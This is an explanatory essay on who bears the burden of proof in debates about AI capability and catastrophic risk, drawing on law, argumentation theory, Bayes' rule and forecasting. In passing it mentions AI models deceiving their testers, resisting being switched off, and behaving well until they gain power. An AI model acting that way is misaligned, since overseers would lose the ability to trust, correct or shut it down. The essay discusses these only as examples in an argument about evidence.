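# The burden of proof in disputes about AI progress and risk

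## What a burden of proof is and how it enters disputes about AI

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence in a dispute. If the side that has the burden supplies none, the other side's position stands. Courts have elaborate rules about who has the burden and how much evidence meets it. Disputes about how capable artificial intelligence will become, how soon, and whether it could end in disaster have no such rules, and a good part of the argument is about who has to prove what.

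Two people can accept the same chart, which shows AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and still disagree about who has to prove their case. One points out that people have predicted ruin from new technologies before and humanity is still here, so anyone who expects this one to cause human extinction must prove it. The other points out that nobody has ever built something more capable than people and kept control of it, so anyone who wants to go ahead must prove that it is safe. Each thinks their own view wins by default if neither of them argues any further.

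People disagree about which side bears the burden. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, put the heavier burden on those who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had called such worries "fearmongering narratives". On the forum LessWrong, *adgeo's shortform* describes friends, fluent in statistics, who respond to the AI trend with the investor's warning that past performance does not guarantee future returns. adgeo replied that the same data can put the burden on either side, depending on the claim. Someone about to buy AI stocks stands to lose if progress stalls, while someone worried about extinction fears that it will continue.

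### The burden in court

Lawyers in common-law countries use "burden of proof" for two duties, which Prakken and Sartor distinguish in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. The standard is low; some judges have required only a "scintilla". A party that does not meet it loses the issue before the jury considers it. The burden of persuasion applies once all the evidence is in, and it determines who loses if the jury remains unconvinced.

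The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on opposite sides of the same question. In a murder trial, the prosecution has to produce evidence of a killing and of intent, but it doesn't have to anticipate every defence the accused might raise. An accused person who pleads self-defence must therefore produce some evidence of it. The prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence.

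Prakken and Sartor add a tactical burden, which no law assigns. After the accused has brought evidence of self-defence, the prosecution will probably lose unless it answers. If it answers well, the accused will probably lose unless they respond in turn. This burden can shift between the two sides any number of times, and people usually mean this burden when they say mid-argument that the burden has shifted.

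The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how much evidence is enough. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, describes the two main standards. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases need only the balance of probabilities, commonly read as "more likely than not". A criminal court can therefore acquit someone of sexual assault and a civil court can hold the same person liable without contradiction. To justify the different standards, Ross starts from the two mistakes a criminal court can make, which are punishing an innocent person and freeing a guilty one. Any change that makes the first mistake rarer makes the second more common, and the standard of proof sets the trade-off between them.

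The effect of the burden of proof is clearest when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that if a case depends on whether some event happened and neither party offers any evidence about it, the party with the burden loses. The burden also settles ties. O'Connor's opinion in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich*, a US Supreme Court case on benefits for miners and harbor workers, described a "true doubt" rule that the Department of Labor then applied, under which the claimant won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. Nobody has ever observed what happens after people build machines much more capable than themselves, so direct evidence on the largest question about AI is nearly absent, and the conclusion depends heavily on who carries the burden.

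### The burden in ordinary argument

Discussions of the burden of proof outside the courts usually start with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook of rhetoric. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) traces most modern accounts back to him. Whately held that some positions enjoy a presumption, meaning that they "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against" them. His examples include the innocence of an accused person, the right of a possessor to their property, every existing institution, and prevailing opinion against any paradox.

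Whately insisted that a presumption is not "a preponderance of probability". A juror may suspect that most people who stand trial are guilty, but must still start by presuming the defendant innocent. People who argue about AI often blur this distinction. "The default is that things turn out fine" might be a rule about who must make their case first, or it might be an estimate that disaster is improbable, which would need its own evidence.

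Presumptions can also conflict. Whately imagined someone who wants to abolish a restriction and faces the presumption against change. That person can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. Both presumptions can be invoked in disputes about AI. Someone who wants to slow development can argue that machines that outthink people would be the biggest change there could be, while an opponent can reply that any slowdown is a restriction and needs a defence.

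Appealing to experts does not avoid this problem. Whately granted a presumption in favor of the most eminent people in a field, but he thought an opposing presumption, that experts favor whatever raises them above everyone else, was often as strong. The editors of *Nature* voiced the same suspicion in an editorial that Price criticized, where they suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Price replied that leading scientists in the field had raised the concern, and that disliking a message is a poor reason to doubt the messenger's expertise.

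The two sides of a dispute may not agree on who has the presumption, a problem the logician Alfred Sidgwick recognized in 1884. A court can enforce its rules, but in everyday argument nobody has the authority to say what counts as a fair presumption. Sidgwick concluded, as Godden and Walton report, that laying the burden on another person amounts to asking a favor. The only penalty for refusing is that the claim stays untested and the audience unconvinced.

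The popular rule that whoever asserts must prove doesn't settle which side bears the burden either. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, finds that it might put the burden on whoever raised the subject, whoever challenges accepted views, or whoever makes a positive claim. Both "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "this system is safe" are positive claims. Read literally, the rule requires each party to prove its own position, and a number of argumentation theorists think this is right when both parties have a position to defend.

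Bodlović also discusses placing the burden on whoever has easier access to the evidence. David tells Luke that he paid for the last round of drinks, so it is Luke's turn. Luke actually paid for that round and has the receipt in his pocket. David made the contested claim, but the argument ends sooner if Luke has to produce the evidence. AI companies are often in Luke's position because they can run tests on unreleased models that outsiders have never seen.

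### Believing a claim and acting on it

Bodlović distinguishes two kinds of presumption. A cognitive presumption applies in inquiry and favors what the evidence already supports, so in a discussion of the Earth's shape, the person who denies that it is a globe bears the burden of proof. A practical presumption applies to decisions people must make under uncertainty and guards against the worse mistake, as the presumption of innocence does. Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* quotes the rhetorician George Campbell on a closely related distinction. Campbell wrote that a speaker who wants a listener to believe something need only show that it is true, but one who wants the listener to act must also show that the action will serve some end.

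Disputes about AI involve two burdens of proof, one on believing a claim and one on acting on it. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down, and a person can think catastrophe from AI unlikely and still hold that a company must show its system is safe before building it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for a burden on acting when he says that uncertainty about the future calls for precaution. This is an argument about what to do, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that catastrophe is more likely. People make the opposite mistake at least as often, when they treat a lack of proof that AI is dangerous as a reason to proceed. The lack of proof may be a good reason not to believe that AI is dangerous, but it takes a further argument to justify proceeding.

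The comparison with courts also fits action better than belief. As Ross says, a court cannot end with a "maybe". Somebody deciding whether to train or release an AI system can't either, because waiting is itself one of the options. A person who is only forming a view can just say "10 percent". The philosopher David Godden goes further and argues that presumption is only a practical notion. For belief, there is a more precise tool than presumption.

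### Bayes' rule, with numbers

That tool is Bayes' rule, the formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20 percent is one chance for and four against, or odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

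Suppose the claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. A skeptic gives it a prior of 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999. A worried person starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Both then see evidence that they agree has a likelihood ratio of 10. The skeptic's odds become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 percent (10/1,009), and the worried person's become 10 to 4, or about 71 percent (10/14). The table extends the calculation to further pieces of evidence, assuming each is equally strong and independent of the others.

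| Pieces of evidence | Skeptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| One | 1% | 71% | 70 |
| Two | 9% | 96% | 87 |
| Three | 50% | 99.6% | 50 |
| Four | 91% | 99.96% | 9 |

Both people reason correctly at every step and agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. Yet the first two pieces move their probabilities further apart in percentage points, and someone listening after the second might well conclude that one of them was being stubborn. The ratio between their odds stays at about 250 throughout. They come to agree only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh both starting points.

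With real evidence about AI, people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If a model deceives its testers in an experiment, a worried person may think this is ten times more probable in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't. A skeptic may think that harmless models would do the same under the same prompting, which makes the ratio about 1 and leaves the skeptic's estimate of the risk roughly unchanged.

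This arithmetic gives a plain meaning to the saying, which Carl Sagan made famous, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. An extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior. Extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio, meaning it is much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, but it needn't be spectacular. To reach even odds, the skeptic above needs evidence with a ratio of 999, while the worried person needs a ratio of 4.

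The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is mathematically sound, but it can't settle which claims are extraordinary. That depends on the prior, which Bayes' theorem takes as an input. The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that risk from AI is the ordinary claim, and that safe AI is the extreme one and lacks extraordinary evidence. A commenter objected that any AI that sells must already do roughly what its users want. This is a decent reply, and also an attempt to move the tactical burden back to those who claim AI is risky. When skeptical and concerned forecasters later debated the question at length, both groups accepted the saying but disagreed about which claim it applied to.

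### Where the starting number comes from

One common way to choose a prior is to find a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and look up the *base rate*, how often the outcome occurred in that set. People who forecast this way take the *outside view*, while those who forecast from the details of the case, such as how AI systems work and who is building them, take the *inside view*. *Superforecasters* are generalist forecasters who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute.

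The choice of reference class can matter a great deal, as two interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast show. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that technological breakthroughs have always prompted countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers) allows no second chance. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the two arguments and found that one root disagreement was whether the record of countermeasures applies to existential risks at all.

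### Three disputes that people run together

"AI risk" covers at least three questions, and a person can carry the burden on one of them without carrying it on the others.

- How capable will AI become, and when?
- How quickly will society change as a result?
- Will the outcome be catastrophic?

Evidence has accumulated fastest on the first. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR found that the best models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour. By December 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take such a person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the famous open problems in mathematics. Anyone who still claims that AI will stall well short of human experts now has a substantial burden of proof.

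Progress in AI capability does much less to settle the other two questions. On the second, Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both men think AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the losses will correct themselves without deliberate policy. The arrival of a more capable model doesn't show which of them is right. On the third, most of the feared catastrophes require a very capable system, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could watch the same system arrive and still disagree about whether anyone can control it.

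That study's wider results are also what one would expect if people mostly share the evidence and differ over what to presume about everything it leaves open. Koçak and colleagues took the opposing arguments about existential risk from the podcast's episodes between 2018 and March 2026 and identified where each pair first diverged. Claims about current facts made up 39 percent of what the two sides said but only 19 percent of their root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11 percent of what they said but 26 percent of the root disagreements, and claims about causes made up 29 percent and 40 percent. The guests all come from a single podcast, language models did the sorting, and the reasons people give on air may not be the ones that convinced them.

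Across all the AI topics in the study, pessimistic conclusions also had slightly more supporting premises on average (5.85) than optimistic ones (5.47). Koçak and colleagues speculate that the pessimists felt compelled to argue at greater length. If so, they may have thought the burden of proof was on them.

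## Philosophical arguments about who must prove what

People who argue about AI rely mostly on four rules for assigning the burden of proof. They put it on whoever makes the claim, wants to depart from the status quo, would expose others to a risk, or would restrict what others may do. People worried about catastrophe tend to use the rule about risk, while those worried about regulation tend to use the rule about restrictions.

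Philosophers have not agreed on a general rule for assigning the burden of proof. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, examined rules that assign it by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe the claim and by its consequences, and concluded that none of them helps with the classic problems of philosophy. Disputes about AI have an advantage over those problems because somebody has to decide what to do, and people can often compare the consequences of a decision even when they can't agree on the facts.

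### Who made the claim, and what came before it

In experiments by Jeremy Bailenson, people tended to put the burden of proof on whoever had started the argument. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) cite that result in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, but argue that people are often wrong about where the burden belongs. In one of their examples, a handyman arrives to clean Tim's gutters with a ladder that is too short. Tim offers his own ladder and says it is safe. Under the popular rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it, the burden is on Tim, and that seems right.

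But the rule gives the right answer here only by coincidence. Suppose Tim had said nothing and the handyman had remarked that the ladder looked unsafe. The handyman would then be making the claim, but nobody would expect him to prove it before refusing to climb. Tim has the burden of proof in both cases because the handyman is the one who could fall.

In a more careful version of the rule, the burden of proof depends on the content of the claim. The philosopher Bill Lycan holds that anyone who calls something impossible, when it isn't obviously impossible, must give an argument. By this rule, Roman Yampolskiy must argue for his claim that controlling a superintelligent system is impossible, and anyone who says that AI could never cause human extinction must argue for that too. Most people in the dispute make neither claim, so Lycan's rule doesn't settle which of them has the burden of proof.

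The rule that favors the status quo is better established. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman, whom *Burden of proof* (1998) quotes, observed that the legal burden favors inertia, because courts leave things as they are until someone shows a reason to change them. Dare and Kingsbury show the harm that inertia can do in science. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, and an Australian gastroenterology conference turned down Marshall's paper, one of only 8 it rejected out of 67. Their 1988 trial of antibiotics clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

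Dare and Kingsbury think that the doctors treated the acid theory as the default and so demanded too much evidence for its rival. They allow that a newcomer to a field often has more work to do, but only because the other side has already done its share. On this view, a consensus is shorthand for evidence already gathered and adds no evidence of its own.

They also give a good defense of the doctors. The acid treatment healed about 95 percent of patients within several weeks and had few side effects, while the antibiotics had known ones. The doctors therefore had some reason to stay with the old treatment, even though the theory behind it was wrong.

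The case for deferring to present practice in AI is weaker, because its safety record comes from systems less capable than the ones people worry about. It is also unclear what counts as leaving things alone, since a company that keeps training larger models is both continuing an existing practice and changing the world.

### When unequal burdens are legitimate

Dare and Kingsbury hold that unequal burdens of proof are rare exceptions, found mainly in activities that aim at something other than truth. In a formal debate, a factual error stands unless the other team points it out, because the judges are comparing performances. A New Zealand court dismissed a drug charge against a man who had marijuana in his pocket, because the police had searched him illegally. The court cared more about how the police behaved than about whether he had the drug. A handyman deciding whether a ladder is safe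 cares more about not falling than about judging the ladder accurately. When people only want to know what is true, Dare and Kingsbury say, everyone has to give reasons.

They admit two exceptions, where an unequal burden helps bring out the truth. The buyer of a used car normally has to find its faults, since the seller has a motive to hide them. A taxpayer has to prove their own income, since the taxpayer keeps the records. An AI company resembles both, because it has a motive to hide its model's faults and keeps the records that could reveal them. The car buyer's rule works tolerably well because a buyer can take the car to a mechanic. Outsiders can't do the same with an unreleased model, so the taxpayer's rule, which would put the burden on the company, seems to fit better.

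In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013) reply that Dare and Kingsbury are right about *attitudinal* burdens, which are requirements to have enough evidence for a position, but wrong about *dialectical* burdens, which are requirements to produce that evidence in a discussion. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct needn't produce evidence, while someone who denies it should expect to be asked for some, though both need evidence for what they believe. The dialectical burden is uneven because a discussion would make no progress if everyone had to defend every commonplace claim.

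The attitudinal burden is different. If a person only wants the truth, it makes no sense to hold a claim and its denial to different standards, because any evidence that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount. Different standards make sense when the person has to act and one mistake would be worse than the other. Aijaz and colleagues contrast the ladder with a fork in the road. A driver late for an appointment loses as much by wrongly turning left as by wrongly turning right, so he should follow the better evidence. The man at the foot of the ladder could die if he wrongly trusts it, but would lose only a morning's work if he wrongly distrusts it.

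Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford go further and drop the burden of proof from inquiry altogether. They argue that a burden needs a threshold to meet, and a person who is just adjusting a degree of belief has none. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) takes the opposing view that lawyers have long practical experience with these problems and that a model based on the legal one can help to analyze ordinary arguments too. That seems reasonable for a discussion that has to end in a decision, but when the question is how likely a catastrophe is, Hahn and Oaksford have the better case, since Bayes' rule handles it without a threshold.

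### The stakes threshold

The ladder argument can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a precaution, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of the precaution, with *L* and *C* in the same units. Assume for now that the precaution removes the risk completely. Going ahead without it then costs *p × L* on average, and taking it costs *C*. The precaution is worthwhile when

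**p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L**

If a catastrophe would cause a loss 1,000 times the cost of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. Someone who is 99.8 percent sure that the catastrophe won't happen should therefore still take the precaution.

By the same figure, someone who wants to skip the precaution has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the catastrophe won't happen. High stakes shift the burden of proof in this sense, since someone who wants the precaution needs to establish only a small probability of catastrophe.

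Few precautions remove a risk completely. If one removes only a share *e* of the risk, its benefit falls to *e × p × L* and the threshold rises to *C / (e × L)*.

| Loss compared with cost of precaution | Threshold if the precaution removes all the risk | Threshold if it removes a tenth of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 times | 1% | 10% |
| 10 times | 10% | never worthwhile |

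Defenders of a vague proposal to "be careful" therefore can't rely on the 0.1 percent figure. They have to say what they would do and how much of the risk that would remove.

*C* should also include the harm done by delay. Suppose slowing AI down would also postpone new medicines, and counting the resulting deaths makes *C* ten times as large. The threshold then rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. That is still low, but it is above some people's estimates of the risk, and they would be right to object. A precaution can also add danger, for example if careful developers stop and careless ones carry on. If it adds more risk than it removes, it isn't justified, however probable the catastrophe is.

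The calculation is a reason to act, like the case for buying fire insurance, but it is not evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Aijaz and colleagues note that a man who sensibly refuses to climb the ladder may have no opinion about whether it is safe. An estimate of 2 percent is still 20 times the threshold in the first row, so a skeptic who argues the estimate down from 20 percent to 2 percent would be wrong to think this removes the case for precaution.

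### Price's low bar

Price turned this reasoning into a slogan, "big bang, low bar", because people who discuss risk in public keep forgetting it, and he wanted something as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation". In an example he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks so that it misses as few real ones as possible. Like a criminal court, it sets its standard to avoid the mistake it considers worse.

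His longer example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's rubber seals had argued for hours that the weather was too cold to fly. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said afterwards that it aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

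With a threshold of 0.1 percent, someone who trusted the managers' figure would launch, but someone who trusted the engineers' figure would not. The low threshold sets how much risk is too much, but people still have to find out how much risk there is.

For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, and he thinks the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species should be no higher. That standard is much stricter than 0.1 percent. Under the formula, it corresponds to a loss 10 million times the cost of the precaution. The comparison is loose, because airlines fly every day and learn from each accident, and nobody can say what would count as a "flight" in AI development.

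A bar this low is open to an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If the loss is large enough, *C / L* is practically zero, so any story about a sufficiently terrible outcome seems to justify any precaution. For example, a stranger could demand your wallet by threatening to use magic to harm a trillion people. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable, but answers that we have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the probabilities experts have given for disaster from AI are far from tiny.

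That answer works if the probabilities deserve some trust. It also makes Price's argument much more ordinary than its critics sometimes suppose, because at an estimated probability of 5 or 10 percent, the case for precaution doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. The reasoning fails for truly tiny probabilities, because someone can always invent an equally unlikely disaster that the precaution itself would cause.

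### Yampolskiy's demand for proof of safety

Yampolskiy puts a much heavier burden on developers. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, he argued that only a pause until developers have concrete, provable safety mechanisms would prevent catastrophe. His reasons are mostly about testing. He said that nobody can anticipate every dangerous behavior, that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and that no test can rule out a system that behaves well until it has gained power. He pointed out that developers already discover some abilities of their models only after releasing them, and he warned that a single failure with a superintelligent system might leave no chance to try again.

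If Yampolskiy is right that such a system can't be controlled, no developer could meet the burden, and the demand for proof amounts to a ban. That might be the correct policy, but he would then have to defend it as a ban, and under Lycan's rule he would have to give an argument that control is impossible. He also said that a global pause isn't feasible. These views are consistent, but together they leave a developer or a government very little to do.

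Yann LeCun replied, in his own interview on the same podcast, that nobody proved jet engines safe in advance. Engineers made them safe through decades of small improvements, and he expects the same of AI because it will advance gradually. If the first jet engines had needed a proof of safety, their development would have stopped. But engineers could learn from engine failures because enough people survived to correct the faults. The analogy therefore holds for AI faults that people can survive and correct, which is most of them so far, but it doesn't apply to faults that people can't.

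A less absolute form of Yampolskiy's demand would require developers to bring the risk below a stated threshold and provide evidence that outsiders can check. Some companies and legislatures have tried similar rules.

### The burden on those who would restrict AI

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) put the burden of proof on people who warn about AI risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he asked them, "What is the testable hypothesis?", what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous. The only reply he reported was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He considered their position unscientific and so extreme that he also questioned their motives.

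Much of this is fair as a demand on belief. Nobody can prove that aliens won't invade next year, but that is no reason to expect them. Someone who predicts catastrophe should be able to name things we would be more likely to see if one were coming. Nobody would survive to observe the result of a test of extinction, but people can test whether models deceive their examiners or resist being switched off. The question about the danger zone is particularly good.

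This argument is weaker as a case for going ahead. Under the stakes threshold, the worried person only has to show a small probability of harm, and the lack of a test doesn't put the probability below that threshold. Andreessen also made claims that need support. He wrote that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology", but Yampolskiy denies that this will be true of future systems. The title of Andreessen's essay is also a forecast, and one could ask what would prove it false.

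The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They start from the political principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing open models has to justify the sacrifice to the people who bear it, so a forecaster whose number it relies on must be able to explain that number, unlike someone betting on the Kentucky Derby.

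Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that nobody can meet this burden for the probability of extinction from AI. They find no past cases similar enough to forecast from. There is also no theory to forecast from, as there is for asteroids, where people can combine the record of thousands of small impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

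Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot stand in for an explanation. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never forecasts below 1 percent, so a one-in-a-million event gets the same forecast as a one-in-a-hundred event. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. A forecaster could therefore enormously exaggerate the probability of rare disasters and still keep an excellent record.

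Those figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the first scoring rule. About 1,000 of those events would have a probability below 1 percent, and around 5 of the 1,000 would happen, compared with the 10 the cautious forecaster expected. Although 100,000 questions is far fewer, almost no one has answered that many, so skill at forecasting elections is still weak evidence of skill at telling a 1 percent risk of extinction from a 0.01 percent one.

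They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they say there are also reasons to suspect underestimates, but they leave these out because the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". Those who want restrictions rely on high estimates, so those are the estimates that need checking.

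This is a clear example of a burden of proof determining which evidence people examine. This approach makes sense if the question is whether a government has justified a restriction. But the result is not a balanced estimate of the risk, because the essay examines errors in only one direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Price about multiplying the probability of a disaster by its harm. They accept that even a 1 percent chance of losing billions of lives would call for drastic measures, so they object to governments using a number with so little behind it. A defender of Price could answer that the threshold doesn't require a precise estimate, only knowledge of whether the risk is above 0.1 percent, and that estimates of 1, 5 and 20 percent are all above it. This answer has some force, but if the estimates are guesses, the belief that the true figure is above 0.1 percent is also a guess.

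Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also make sense if the risk is high. Both questions seem valid, the second because a policy that helps only when the risk is small doesn't make sense across the range of estimates.

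### Whether uncertainty favors either side

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen concluded on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that uncertainty about AI was a reason for society to go ahead with it. He argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen their effects on Europe, and that people today are in the same position with AI. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many, so he gave little weight to the fact that someone could describe it.

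The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days that Cowen had committed what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander added that someone truly ignorant about a claim has no grounds for giving it a very low probability. Anyone who does so is relying on some further argument and should state it.

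Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't favor safety, but it doesn't favor danger either. Someone who knew nothing about AI might put even odds on it causing extinction, but by the same reasoning they would put even odds on it ending all disease, and on it doing neither, and those odds can't all be right. Cowen also argued that more intelligence would bring large benefits and help with other threats to humanity, and that an American halt would leave AI development to China. These arguments are about the downsides of a precaution and how much risk it would remove, and they would matter just as much if the future were easy to predict.

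### Which premises people disagree about

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues gives some evidence about which premises people actually disagree about. Its December 2025 version covers 463 transcripts and sorts the premises into five types. Two language models separately listed the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones that the argument needed, and another model reconciled the lists. On existential risk, this produced 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments. Pairing each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one gives 1,118 pairs, and 1,072 of them contained a real disagreement. The models counted a conflict as the root disagreement only if it didn't depend on an earlier one.

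| Type of premise | Example from the podcast | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current fact | Developers find some abilities of their models only after release | 38% | 19% |
| Forecast | Society will improve its safeguards as AI advances | 15% | 27% |
| Cause | One failure of a superintelligent system could be fatal to humanity | 28% | 37% |
| Definition | Existential risk means the destruction of humanity | 4% | 17% |
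| Moral judgment | The destruction of humanity is bad | 15% | 1% |

The version with episodes up to March 2026 has similar shares for facts, forecasts and causes. Definitions are rare in the arguments, but when one appears, it is surprisingly often the point on which the two sides disagree.

The figure for moral judgments has two limitations. Across all the AI topics, speakers left more than 90 percent of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them, and the premises they supplied were often as uncontroversial as the example in the table. The study also compared views on how dangerous AI is, not on what anyone should do about it. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether a company may impose a small risk of it, or whether a government may restrict the company. This method would mostly miss such moral disagreements about the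 burden of proof.

When disagreements were about causes, Koçak and colleagues repeatedly found the same division. Optimists tended to see AI as something people design, so that its dangers are faults engineers can fix, while pessimists tended to see it as emerging from training in ways its makers can't foresee. The December version traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to this division, with LeCun holding that design can control how an AI behaves and Yampolskiy that control is impossible. The later version traced it to the record of countermeasures instead, so the root identified for any one disagreement is best treated as approximate.

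Whether AI systems are designed or emergent affects whether a developer could ever meet the burden of proof. If people design AI systems in the full sense, a developer can show that a system is safe much as an engineer does for a bridge. If the important behavior emerges unpredictably, passing every test so far proves much less. Koçak and colleagues think experiments and simulations could settle some narrower questions, such as what a particular regulation would do, but they doubt that evidence can do much to settle whether the danger comes from human misuse or is inherent in advanced AI.

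## How the choice of reference class sets the starting probability

A base rate depends on which past cases a forecaster counts as similar, and any event resembles many different sets of them. The logician John Venn illustrated this problem in the nineteenth century with an imaginary patient. Suppose nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira are harmed by the move, while nine out of ten people with consumption who move there benefit. John Smith is English and has consumption. The first base rate gives him a 10 percent chance of benefiting and the second gives him 90 percent, and both statistics could be correct.

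Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for Smith would be English people with consumption who moved to Madeira. That works if records exist. For something that has never happened, the narrowest class has no past cases, so the forecaster has to widen it by ignoring some feature of the event. Alan Hájek later argued that the problem affects everyone who uses probabilities, including people who treat them as degrees of belief, because they too must decide which facts about a case to count.

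Advanced AI is a technology, a goal that a scientific field has pursued for decades, a possible jump in economic growth and a subject of prophecy. Each description places it among different past cases, which give a different starting probability.

### Laplace's rule and the starting date

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance is equally likely at first. Under these assumptions, the probability that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1) / (N + 2).

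The same rule works for a run of failures. After n failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1) / (n + 2), the chance for the year after that is (n + 2) / (n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator:

**chance of no success in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 64 years without AGI up to 2020. The chance of no AGI in the following 16 years is 65/81, or about 80 percent, which leaves about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

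Someone could object that people have been trying to automate their work since civilization began, roughly 10,000 years ago. The chance of failure is then 10,001/10,017, which leaves a 0.16 percent chance of AGI. Both calculations use the same rule and the same fact, that nobody had built AGI by 2020, so the more than 120-fold difference between their answers comes entirely from the starting date.

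Neither number is a good estimate. The low one assumes that a year in the Bronze Age contained as much technological effort as a year in the 1990s. Davidson tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years between 5000 BC and 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years, and Laplace's rule gives a 5 to 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The 20 percent figure has the opposite fault. It comes from a rule that would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. Nobody who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have believed that in 1956. The result also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83 percent, and if each lasts a month, it rises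 to 99 percent.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

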